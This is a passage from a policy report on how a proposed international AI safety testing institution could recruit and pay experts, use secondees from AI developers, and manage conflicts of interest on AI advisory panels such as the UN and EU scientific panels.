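Turnover is high at the developers too. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) reports that Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI this summer, that the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic, and that several of Meta's expensive recruits departed soon after arriving. If companies with that much money can't keep their staff, a public employer should plan for experts to stay two or three years rather than ten, and make sure that their methods, test tasks and records remain when they leave.

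### The American counterpart

CAISI has had less money and less stability. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and this autumn changed its name for the second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its tasks; we still call it "CAISI" below. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff in October 2024, and no reliable current figure seems to be public.

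Estimates of CAISI's budget differ because they count different things. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, gives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants CAISI to grow, puts this year's funding at about $15 million by adding a share of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing power or outside contracts.

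IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns it, but the White House has requested $27 million for 2027. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to give CAISI a basis in law, suggested a figure close to $100 million. A legal basis could also make CAISI more stable, which Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues might help it attract talent. That seems right, since few people leave a well-paid job for an office that the next administration might close.

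People in the industry have complained that CAISI lacks the technical expertise and money to examine increasingly complex frontier models properly, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. The complaint appeared in coverage of the three companies' plans for their own safety body, so whoever made it may have had a reason to make CAISI look weak. Still, the claim about money is hard to dispute, because the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI would benefit from more resources. The claim about expertise is harder to judge from outside. CAISI has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, but that doesn't show how well it can assess an unreleased American one.

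The developers also have some influence over the problem they describe, because they compete with governments for the same few experts and decide how much access a government tester gets. A tester with a small budget and limited access will look less expert than it is.

### When the employer is international

An institution inside the United Nations would normally join the UN common system, the shared pay and employment rules that cover the UN and most of its agencies, including the IAEA. These rules exist partly to stop the agencies from outbidding one another for staff.

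Under the Noblemaire principle, which dates from the League of Nations, UN salaries for specialists should be high enough to attract people from the country with the best-paid civil service. In practice, the UN compares its pay with that of the US federal government. The General Assembly aims to keep the take-home pay of UN professionals in New York 10 to 20 percent above that of American officials in similar jobs in Washington, ideally 15 percent. Staff receive a base salary that is the same worldwide, plus an adjustment for the local cost of living.

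A senior specialist at the UN is graded P-5, roughly equivalent to GS-15, the top ordinary grade in the American civil service. IFP gives the highest GS-15 salary in Washington as $195,200. If an official pays a fifth of that in income tax, about $156,000 is left. Under the UN pay rule, the specialist should take home about 15 percent more, or about $180,000. This is an estimate rather than a figure from the UN salary scale, and actual pay depends on seniority and duty station.

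The table compares that estimate with figures for the other employers. It converts pounds at $1.33, the rate in the New York Times report, and leaves out pension and social insurance contributions. The American rows assume a married couple with one income. The two developer rows are illustrations, not advertised offers. They assume a $400,000 salary and then add $1.6 million in shares, which the engineer receives in equal parts over four years.

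| Post | Pay before tax | Rough take-home pay after income tax |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, level 7 | £145,000 ($193,000) | $125,000 |
| US government, top of GS-15 | $195,200 | $156,000 |
| UN senior specialist, New York | Most countries do not tax it | $180,000 |
| Developer, salary only (illustrative) | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| Developer, salary and shares (illustrative) | $800,000 | $540,000 |

So the UN would probably pay more than UK AISI does. New York rents would offset some of the difference, but UK AISI has hired good people with a smaller offer, so ordinary UN pay wouldn't stop the institution from hiring them too. In this example, someone leaving a developer would still give up 40 percent of her take-home pay, or two-thirds if her shares are included. If she left halfway through the four years, she would also forfeit shares worth $800,000. These ratios would change with different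 assumptions, and the least certain assumption is the value of the shares, which depends on what investors will pay for the company later.

Matching the last row for 40 specialists would cost the institution an extra $14.4 million a year in take-home pay. A group of governments could afford that, but they would have to justify to every other UN agency paying an engineer more than the UN Secretary-General.

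Nationality would be another difficulty. Article 101 of the UN Charter makes efficiency, competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" in hiring, with "due regard" for recruiting as widely as possible across the world. But governments watch how many posts their citizens hold, and the UN Secretariat calculates a desirable range of posts for each country, based mainly on its membership and its contribution to the budget.

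Few countries have trained elicitation specialists, so the institution would struggle to apply such ranges to a team of eight. It could instead apply them across the whole staff and recruit its statisticians, biologists and security testers from everywhere, since those skills are far more widespread. International organisations also usually prefer to hire citizens of their member states. If the United States stays out, a rule to that effect would exclude many of the people who know American models best, so the founders would have to write in an exception at the start.

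UN staff typically begin on a fixed-term contract of one to five years. The IAEA's Statute goes further and calls for keeping permanent staff to a minimum. The agency normally hires professionals for three years at first and lets few stay beyond about seven. This policy brings in people with recent experience and sends trained inspectors back to their own countries, but it also pushes experienced people out, so the agency has to keep recruiting replacements. A technical team of 40 needs about six new people a year if the average stay is seven years, and 13 if it is three.

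Applying the IAEA's term limits to every expert would be a mistake, because only some knowledge goes out of date quickly. Elicitation skills do, so the institution could hire people for those skills on three-year contracts and lose little when they leave. It could offer a career to statisticians and the people who maintain the secret test networks, who become more useful with time. The drawback of short contracts is that evaluators will be looking for another job in their last year, quite possibly at one of the companies whose models they test.

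### Four ways to organise it

Britain's technical allowance shows how **a special pay scale** could work inside the UN. The institution would keep its normal grades and add a supplement for a short list of skills. The General Assembly sets UN pay, so a majority of states would have to agree, including many whose citizens would rarely qualify. Other agencies would ask for the same supplement for their own AI staff. States would accept the allowance more readily if it were temporary and reviewed every few years, but recruits would then value it less because they couldn't count on keeping it.

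The founders of a body outside the UN could set their own rules on staff pay, contracts and nationality, as the member states of the OECD and the physics laboratory CERN do. This would be quicker, but the body would have fewer members and a weaker claim to represent the world. It would also have to negotiate its own legal immunities and set up its own pension scheme.

With **pooled national institutes**, experts would stay on their governments' payrolls and work together on international tasks. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) sketched such an arrangement, with a small secretariat made up of permanent members from the most developed institutes and others in rotation. Companies would be admitted only as observers, to limit industry capture. Andy Burnham has since said that he is opening up UK AISI's expertise to other countries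 (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*), which would provide part of what this arrangement needs.

Pooling avoids the pay problem, but the members would bring very unequal resources. A Senate committee heard that Australia's institute has a fraction of the funding of its foreign counterparts (Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*). The members might also withhold what the others most need. Adan and colleagues expect institutes to be reluctant to share elicitation techniques, because a rival could use them to build stronger systems. National staff also have instructions from their own governments. CAISI's official tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so its employees would be in a difficult position if they helped an international body write binding standards.

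**A small core staff that contracts out** could buy skills at market rates without putting anyone on the payroll at three times the normal salary. Independent evaluators, universities and security firms would do most of the testing. The cyber standard in the first section needs core staff who understand attackers, test networks, elicitation, statistics, safeguards and changes to models. Having two people for each subject, so that work can continue if one resigns, would require 12. Biological risks and loss of control would need some of the same people and some new ones, which suggests a core of about 30. At IFP's figure of $350,000 each, they would cost $10.5 million a year, about as much as CAISI now receives for all its work.

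The last two arrangements work well together. A core of this size could contract out routine testing and call on national institutes for work that needs their facilities or clearances. But neither arrangement works if the core can't recruit good people, so the founders would still need either the allowance or the freedom to set their own pay. If the General Assembly refuses the allowance, the case for leaving the UN altogether gets stronger.

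### What in-house experts can do, and what they can't

An institution with no experts of its own could commission a report but couldn't tell whether it was any good. Suppose the limit for a test is 5 percent, and a contractor finds that a model took over a simulated network in 2 percent of its attempts. An experienced engineer on the institution's staff would ask to see the failures. If she found that in half of them the model had chosen the right attack but typed a command in a format that the test software didn't accept, she would tell the contractor to fix the software. A lawyer or diplomat reading the same report would see only that the result was below the limit. The nuclear industry calls an organisation that can specify outside work and judge the results an "intelligent customer".

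The same skill helps a public body check developers' claims. When a company says that a proposed safeguard is technically impossible, the body's staff need to know whether it is impossible, expensive or just inconvenient. If they have to ask another developer, the body has already lost some of its independence. UK AISI's staff have enough of this skill to find serious gaps in every leading model they have tested.

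In-house expertise doesn't give a public body access to models, though. In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In September, with much the same staff, it got no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Later that month Anthropic and OpenAI withheld further models at the White House's request, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Only weeks earlier, UK AISI had tested another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. UK AISI had no right of access to the models, and paying higher salaries to recruit experts would not have given it one.

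## Can companies lend their staff to an international body?

Through secondment, a developer could lend the proposed institution an engineer with current knowledge of frontier models, and she would not have to give up her career there. But the institution would then have a team member with a job waiting at a company it judges. International bodies disagree about whether this is acceptable. The World Health Organization (WHO) refuses all secondees from companies, while the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose financial reporting rules companies follow in more than a hundred countries, routinely borrows them.

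### Who pays the secondee

| Form | Who pays her | Existing example | What still ties her to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company keeps paying | The company | WHO's "direct-pay" secondments, open to universities and non-profits but not to companies | Salary, bonus, shares and career |
| The body reimburses the company | The company, which gets some or all of the money back | Accounting firms' staff at the IASB | The same ties, although the company's gift is smaller or gone |
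| Unpaid leave with a right to return | The body | The US government's Tech Force | Career, and any shares she keeps |

Formally, a lent employee follows the host's instructions in all three forms. The UN's internal rules, *Gratis personnel* (1999), forbid lent staff to seek or accept instructions from anyone outside the UN, even though the lender pays their whole salary. But her loyalty will also depend on who decides her next bonus and promotion, which in the first two forms is the company.

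Reimbursement may also cover less than it seems to. If a developer pays an engineer $400,000 and the institution refunds a standard rate of $250,000, the developer is still giving the institution $150,000 a year. Unpaid leave would end that subsidy, but on the previous section's rough figures, the engineer's take-home pay would fall from $300,000 to $180,000 for a year. Many engineers could accept that if they still had their shares when they returned, but the shares are also their strongest financial tie to the company.

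### Why WHO refuses company staff and accountants borrow them

Gopakumar (2016) reported in *WHO* that the organisation's member states agreed on the ban on staff lent by companies in April 2016, on the first day of the last round of talks. The ban is one sentence in WHO's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016), which still governs how the organisation deals with companies, foundations, universities and non-profits. The framework lists risks of such dealings, including undue influence on standards, a competitive advantage for one company, and the whitewashing of a company's image. It counts gathering information and preparing the text as part of setting a standard, so a company employee who only helped with the drafting would still be involved in the work WHO most wants to protect.

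Universities, foundations and non-profits may lend people to WHO for up to two years. WHO's staff manual bars all secondees from management and from posts that approve norms and standards, and they may not act as a liaison to their home employer. Each secondee must declare their interests beforehand, and WHO lists secondments from these organisations in a public register.

A company can still get around the ban by funding a non-profit that then lends its staff. Intellectual Property Watch's *Industry, NGOs On Staff At WHO?* reports that a delegate at the 2017 World Health Assembly asked WHO to refuse secondees from organisations that depend heavily on industry money. The United States objected to restricting organisations on suspicion alone. WHO can already treat a non-profit as a company if industry has enough influence over it. The proposed institution would need a similar test for evaluators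 that depend on developers' contracts or donations.

WHO bans companies from lending it staff, and it can probably do without them more easily than an AI body could. It can find epidemiologists and doctors in universities, hospitals and health ministries, whereas most people with recent experience of eliciting frontier models' capabilities work for the developers.

The IASB faces a similar problem, because the large accounting firms and the companies that prepare accounts know best how its rules work in practice. The IFRS Foundation, which runs the board, borrows a small proportion of its technical staff from both for up to two years. The Foundation puts candidates through its normal selection process and pays their employers a standard rate. National regulators and standard-setters also lend staff, but at their own expense.

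Some of these relationships continue after the placement ends. Gary Berchowitz, a partner at the accounting firm PwC, was once a practice fellow at the foundation, according to The Accountant. Forvis Mazars' *Appointments to the IFRS Interpretations Committee* records that in July 2025 he began a three-year term on the 14-member committee that interprets the board's standards. The committee gains a member with experience at both the foundation and an accounting firm, but this also means that a PwC partner has a say in how the standards are interpreted. This can happen without anyone behaving improperly.

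The accounting example supports lending staff to write general rules more strongly than it supports lending them to an AI inspectorate, because the IASB doesn't decide whether a particular company's accounts pass. The American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), does inspect firms, and it is more cautious in its new fellowship. It hires practising auditors for two years to work on its standards and pays them itself, with a salary range in Washington of $164,800 to $258,280 (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Launches Audit Practitioner Fellowship Program*). Fellows must disclose their finances and keep non-public information confidential.

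### Why the UN restricted free staff

The UN borrowed staff on a much larger scale in the 1990s, when governments lent it people at no charge. These "gratis personnel" planned peacekeeping operations, worked for the prosecutors of war crimes in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia, and inspected weapons sites in Iraq. By March 1997 there were 442 of them.

Developing countries were the main critics. About 80 percent of the lent staff came from developed countries, according to a United Nations press release (1997). Tanzania, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, complained that the system had virtually shut out poorer countries. It also pointed out that some of the states pressing hardest for a smaller UN budget were happy to send their own people instead. Cuba accused lenders of wanting to infiltrate the Secretariat and collect sensitive information, according to the UN's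 account of the debate. The United States and the European Union replied that the UN needed the expertise, and the EU's speaker said that the prosecutors could not have achieved their results without it.

Staff lent for free also cost the UN money. Offices, equipment, travel and support for 124 military officers came to about a third of what their governments spent on their salaries, but the UN's standard charge to lenders was 13 percent.

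In September 1997 the General Assembly adopted resolution 51/243 without a vote. The United Nations' *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997) summarises the resolution as barring the UN from using free staff to save money or fill ordinary posts. The UN may accept such staff only for very specialised skills that it lacks, or as urgent, temporary help with a new mandate.

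If the institution belonged to the UN Secretariat, it could use the second exception to borrow staff while getting started, but only until about six months after the expected approval of a budget. Specialists may come for up to a year initially, and only for skills that the Secretariat doesn't need continuously. An AI testing body would need elicitation skills continuously, so it would soon have to recruit permanent staff who had them. The rules mention lenders other than governments, but they require UN departments to ask member states for nominations, so a developer's engineer would probably need a government to nominate her.

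The objections from 1997 would apply more strongly to AI. If developers lent staff, nearly all of the staff would come from companies in two or three countries, and governments that had underfunded the institution could offer the companies' help as a substitute for funding.

### How the IAEA protects secrets

The IAEA has its own system of "cost-free experts". According to IAEA's *Cost-free experts*, a type A expert becomes an agency employee under the Director General's authority. Her government covers the cost, but the agency pays her. A type B expert works under a separate agreement, and her government pays her directly. (Type C splits the costs for experts from certain developing countries.)

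Only type A experts may see "Safeguards Confidential" information. IAEA's *Cost-Free Experts* (2019) traces this rule to the agency's duty to protect what it learns through inspection agreements. Type A experts may not manage staff, make policy or take decisions, and the government has to propose at least three qualified candidates for each post.

The United States sponsored more than 170 cost-free experts at the IAEA between 1977 and March 2004, or about six a year, according to SSTS's *Cost-Free Experts* (2004), an American policy document. Some were recruited through the national laboratories. A technical agency can therefore use borrowed specialists for decades. But the lenders are mainly governments, and a national laboratory doesn't usually have a product that needs the IAEA's approval.

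An AI body could copy the confidentiality rule by barring one developer's employees from seeing another developer's files. It could also copy the recruitment route by borrowing experts from national AI safety institutes, but those experts would still answer to their own governments. Officials at CAISI have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

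### What AI developers have lent so far

Few secondments from AI developers to governments are documented, and there seems to be no public record of one to an office that tests frontier models. UK AISI's well-known recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed employers rather than joining on secondment.

The nearest example is the US Tech Force, which the Trump administration launched in December 2025 to modernise federal technology. Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* (2025) reported a target of 1,000 recruits on salaries of $135,000 to $195,000. Companies can lend employees for two years, who take leave, keep their shares and then return. The partners listed by OPM, the government's personnel office, include OpenAI, xAI, Google Public Sector, Meta and Microsoft, but not Anthropic. A listed partner may not have sent anyone, and there seems to be no public count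 of how many people the AI developers have lent.

Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reported that the Justice Department has allowed Tech Force members to keep company shares they have not yet fully earned. Ethics experts told the publication they were sceptical. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, promised safeguards, including limits on the posts that people from industry could fill, according to Fortune (2026). Federal law already bars employees from official decisions that would directly affect their finances. This restriction may be manageable for an engineer who modernises a benefits website, but it could exclude her from much of the work in an office that judges AI models.

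Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, was hired by the government rather than lent to it. He moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to lead CAISI in April 2026, but held the post for only four days. White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Giving up the shares had not been enough to settle that concern, and engineers who are thinking of taking leave for public service will have noticed.

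Japan is more relaxed about people with two employers. Akiko Murakami, the head of its AI Safety Institute, was also a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo, according to her slides, *世界のAI安全性の動きとAIセーフティーインスティテュートについて* (2025). The institute also publishes a guide for prospective recruits and secondees, *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025). However, Sompo doesn't train frontier models, so Murakami's position is a weak precedent for a secondee from OpenAI.

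### A worked case: twelve months away from Developer A

Suppose a researcher from Developer A spends a year helping the institution write the cyber-capability standard from the first section while A prepares to release a model that the standard will cover.

A's best cyber evaluators are busy with the release, so A may offer someone it can spare, or someone who shares its views on regulation. Asking for three candidates, as the IAEA does, helps only a little if A chooses all three. An open call would be better, because researchers would apply directly and A would decide only whether to grant them leave. Security checks could also use up part of the year. American clearances typically take months or more, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*.

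Then she declares her interests. Suppose she is halfway through the share package from the previous section, worth $1.6 million over four years, so she owns half the shares and expects the rest after she returns. If a strict standard delayed the release and A's share price fell by 5 percent, she would lose $80,000 on paper, almost half a year's take-home pay at the UN. Most clauses would have a smaller effect. Her career may matter more, because the managers who will decide her next promotion want the release to go ahead.

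**Drafting.** The third clause of the standard limits the computing power evaluators may use per attempt. Suppose A's internal tests show that its new model takes over the simulated network in 3 percent of attempts using $100 of computing power each, and in 9 percent using $1,000 each. The threshold is 5 percent. With a $100 limit, the model will probably pass if the evaluators make enough attempts. With a $1,000 limit, it will almost certainly fail, and A will need the extra safeguards before releasing the model.

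The researcher recommends $100, because evaluators could then make ten times as many attempts for the same money and get a more precise result. The argument is reasonable, and she may believe it. Her colleagues cannot know that choosing $100 also determines whether A's model passes.

If she preferred $1,000, her contract would probably forbid her to reveal her best evidence, the jump from 3 to 9 percent, because it is A's trade secret. Recusal (stepping aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest) would solve the ethical problem, but the institution would lose her help on the clause where it most needed an elicitation expert.

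**Access to rivals' data.** To check the draft, the institution asks Developer B for the logs of B's cyber tests. The logs show how B's agents recover after a failed command and include two methods that B tried for months and abandoned. UN rules would bind A's researcher to secrecy even after she left the institution, and would forbid her to use the information for personal gain. But she would still remember which methods failed. Back at A, she could steer her team away from them without disclosing anything, and B could never prove that she had.

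B can foresee this and may send a shorter log or none. If several developers did the same, the institution would lose more information than one secondee could bring. It would have to keep rivals' files on separate computer systems that she cannot access. The secret test networks need similar protection. If she has seen all ten, the institution should replace them before it tests A's model, since A could train the model on similar networks.

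In the thirteenth month she is back at A, which is about to submit its model. She knows how the evaluators choose their tasks and which weaknesses they tend to miss. Some of this knowledge helps everybody, because A will understand the standard and send better evidence. But it could also help A pass the test without making the model safer.

The UN bars lent staff from taking Secretariat posts for six months after their service, but the rule doesn't restrict what they do for their old employer. A long cooling-off period would conflict with a lent employee's right to return to her company. The institution could ask the company to keep her off the release and out of its dealings with the evaluators, though it would have trouble checking compliance.

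Borrowing one researcher each from companies A, B and C would reduce the danger that a clause favours A. If A's researcher proposed a test that suited her employer, the other two would have a reason to object. They would have much less reason to object to a rule that was easier for all three companies to meet, such as a re-test every 24 months instead of every 12.

### Which work to give to secondees

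The safest use of secondees is teaching. An engineer from a developer could use an open-weight model to show the institution's staff how to improve the model's tools, recognise a misleading failure and raise the success rate. The staff could run the model at $100 and $1,000 per attempt to see how much the budget matters, without anyone revealing A's figures. The skills would then stay with the institution's own staff.

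Secondees could also build the testing software, which runs the attempts, records every command and catches formatting errors. If the institution publishes the code, rival companies and universities can check it for mistakes or favouritism. Secondees could build practice networks too, while permanent staff and outside security testers design the secret ones.

Drafting technical clauses is harder to classify. A secondee could write a signed, public comment on the elicitation clause, naming her employer, and permanent staff could decide what to do with it. They would still get her advice, and other companies could challenge it. But this looks a lot like ordinary consultation, which would not require a year-long secondment.

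An employee on loan from a company should not set thresholds or decide which safeguards are good enough, because her employer would have to pay to meet strict requirements. She also should not judge a named model, whether it comes from her employer or a rival. This excludes her from deciding whether an evaluation drew out a model's full ability, which is the task where the institution will most want a developer's engineer.

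Of the three forms, unpaid leave seems best, because the institution pays the secondee and assesses her work. The institution should bar her from earning more company shares while she is away, even if that puts some candidates off. Reimbursement could be enough for a three-month teaching post with no access to confidential files. If the company kept paying her in full, the institution would save money but struggle to convince anyone that it was independent.

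## What can advisory and scientific panels contribute?

A developer's expert could also help the proposed institution without leaving her job, by joining an advisory panel. Such a panel gives advice or assesses evidence but doesn't make binding decisions. A company unwilling to lend an engineer for a year might spare her for a few days a month. Three existing panels deal with frontier AI safety, and each treats company employees differently. The UN panel gives them seats, the *International AI Safety Report* uses them as reviewers, and the EU's scientific panel excludes them.

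### Three different jobs

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, has 40 members who serve three-year terms. They synthesise existing research in an annual report and write thematic briefs on urgent topics. They can describe policy options but not prescribe one, and their remit excludes military AI (press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). This exclusion makes it awkward to write a standard on cyber capability, because armies and intelligence agencies may want the capabilities the standard would restrict.

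The safety report grew out of the summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it, and he works with a team of writers. The government's web page on the process, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), describes an advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. If they can't agree, the report can record the dissenting views. Company reviewers comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to change. The government's summary of the procedures doesn't mention these reviewers, so readers can't tell from it how much a developer's comments might alter a chapter. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, and the safety report could do the same.

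Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. If the two bodies reach the same conclusion, governments shouldn't treat this as two fully independent opinions.

The EU panel is much closer to enforcement. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act against general-purpose models, and the panel advises it on which models carry systemic risk and how to test them. The panel can also issue formal warnings about such risks, called "qualified alerts", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the Act, the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. The UN panel and the safety report's writers have no comparable powers.

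| | UN panel | *International AI Safety Report* | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Summarise the science on the safety of advanced AI | Support enforcement of the AI Act, mainly for general-purpose models |
| Selection | The General Assembly appoints 40 people from the Secretary-General's shortlist | Britain chose the chair; governments and international bodies nominate advisers | The Commission appoints 60 people after an open call |
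| Company employees | May be members, in a personal capacity | May review drafts | May not be members if they work for an AI provider |
| Members' interests | No published declarations | No disclosure rule in the government's summary | Published declarations |
| Output | Annual reports and thematic briefs | Periodic reports | Opinions, recommendations and qualified alerts |

### The company members of the UN panel

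Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. According to the list on the panel's website, *Panel Members*, the four are Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who runs Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya; and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce. A fifth member, Andrei Neznamov, works for the Russian bank Sberbank, which develops its own language models. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

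Of these five biographies, only Nickel's mentions frontier AI, and none mentions eliciting a model's abilities or breaking its safeguards. A healthcare specialist at Google may have no more access to an unreleased model's test logs than a university professor. The panel therefore appears to have a conflict of interest but may not gain the tacit knowledge that might justify it.

As UN experts on mission, the members promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Staff on loan make a similar promise, but neither promise removes the influence of a person's shareholdings or career.

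Oweke, who used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that governments widely agreed on protecting the panel from big technology companies but argued much more about protecting it from governments' own influence. Developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative role and more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The resolution they adopted left the panel to write its own rules of procedure, including any on conflicts of interest.

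### Money and declarations

The panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. Tucker and colleagues complained in July that the panel had named its donors but not the amounts or conditions of their donations, and had published no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They want full declarations, a standing conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules, and pooled funding in place of national donations that might favour particular work.

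They also want the scientists separated from the secretariat. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat and also pursues its own policies. According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give that office the job. The panel already has a partial safeguard, because the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration. According to the September press release, the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, which settles a question Tucker and colleagues had raised. Governments, by contrast, approve the IPCC's summaries line by line.

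Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The effect of such ties on a report is hard to predict. A donor with money in a developer might want a mild report, but a donor who backed that developer out of worry about dangerous AI might want an alarming one. Publishing the amounts and conditions of donations, along with declarations of interest, would let readers look for either kind of influence, though it wouldn't remove it.

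The critics have ties too, and they disclose them. One critic, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published the critique, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. These disclosures help readers weigh the article, but the panel provides no comparable disclosures for its own report.

### How the EU keeps developers out

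Implementing Regulation 2025/454 sets the conditions for the EU panel. Members may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) applied the rule from the date of application. The rule covers providers of any AI system, so an employee of a company that sells software for reading X-rays is as ineligible as an employee of OpenAI. Read literally, the ban on contracts would also exclude a professor who pays for ChatGPT, though the Commission presumably doesn't intend that.

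Candidates also had to declare any jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, advisory roles and research funding from the previous five years, including support that went to their institution. They had to disclose larger current investments and any relevant interests of close relatives. The Commission publishes the declarations of the people it appoints.

The rules require disclosure covering these five years but don't impose a waiting period. An engineer who left a developer in August 2025 could have applied before the September deadline, and the Commission would have decided whether she was independent enough. An employee of a testing firm that depends on developers' contracts could also pass the literal test, because the contracts belong to her employer. Her declaration should reveal the connection, but the panel's secretariat, which the Commission provides, would still have to decide what to do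 about it.

The Commission announced on 1 June 2026 that it had appointed experts to all 60 planned seats (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). At least 48 should be nationals of the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. The announcement gave no names, but the University of Cambridge has identified five members who work or used to work at its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence: Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto. People with ties to one research centre therefore hold a twelfth of the seats, which may be a sign that the pool of independent specialists is small.

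Some of the expertise the Commission sought in its call is hard to gain outside a developer. It asked for people who understand developers' internal audits and who know how to prevent the theft of model weights or stop a model from copying itself elsewhere. The Commission says its appointees have experience in frontier AI and industry, so some of them have probably worked for AI companies.

Current company employees can sit on a separate Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day. It has 174 members from academia, civil society and industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The forum advises on a wide range of issues, including standards, but unlike the scientific panel, it has no role in alerts about particular models.

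### Should a panel eliminate conflicts or manage them?

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wanted the Commission to be stricter. Its letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety regulator, who wrote that conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." The AI Act instead requires the AI Office to "actively manage" conflicts.

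ICCL gave two main reasons. Developers have funded academics and think tanks for years, so an expert can depend on their money without having worked for them. Companies can also challenge official decisions in court if the experts behind them were not impartial, as happened in a pharmaceuticals case in March 2024.

The first reason is a good argument for looking beyond employment contracts, but it also makes ICCL's remedy harder to apply. If company money has spread through universities as widely as ICCL fears, a panel that excludes everyone who has benefited from it will lose many of the people who understand frontier models. ICCL expected the Commission to have little trouble filling the panel, because the EU and its member states fund leading academics themselves. The Commission did fill its 60 seats, so a large panel can do without current employees and contractors of AI providers. That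 doesn't prove conflicts of interest can be eliminated, because the EU conditions only require experts to disclose past jobs and research grants.

The legal argument is stronger, but mainly for panels whose work leads to binding decisions. If the EU panel issued an alert about a developer's model and a fine followed, the developer's lawyers would look for a rival's employee among the experts. The UN panel's annual report imposes no obligations, so a conflict of interest there would damage the report's credibility but give companies little to challenge in court. The proposed institution could reasonably apply stricter rules to a panel that judges named models than to one that summarises research.

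*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, suggested a compromise while governments were still negotiating the UN panel. It aimed to give the panel up-to-date information while keeping independent experts in control of the annual report. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to industry or government would write that report. A separate industry council, with members from large developers and smaller firms, would meet at least three times a year and comment on drafts. Four working groups would each have 15 to 20 experts, up to three of whom could have ties to industry or civil society.

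Three seats out of 15 or 20 is 15 to 20 percent, more than the 10 percent Oweke counted on the UN panel. The voting rule matters more than the number of seats, because working groups would decide by consensus under the proposal, and even one company employee could delay a text. Morse and colleagues suggest asking the groups to report all credible positions, which would let the majority publish the objection and proceed with the text.

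The industry council could add footnotes to the annual report, but only if all its members agreed. Small firms and large developers often want different things from a safety standard, so footnotes would mostly appear where the whole industry shared an interest. Readers would learn what companies jointly oppose, which is useful, but a shared objection isn't necessarily technically correct.

The proposal also has a gap, because its definition of a tie covers current jobs and significant consultancy pay but not shares. Under that wording, the engineer in the previous section, who owned $800,000 in company shares, could qualify for the main committee the day after she resigned. The EU's declaration form would at least reveal the shares.

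### What would a panel without company employees miss?

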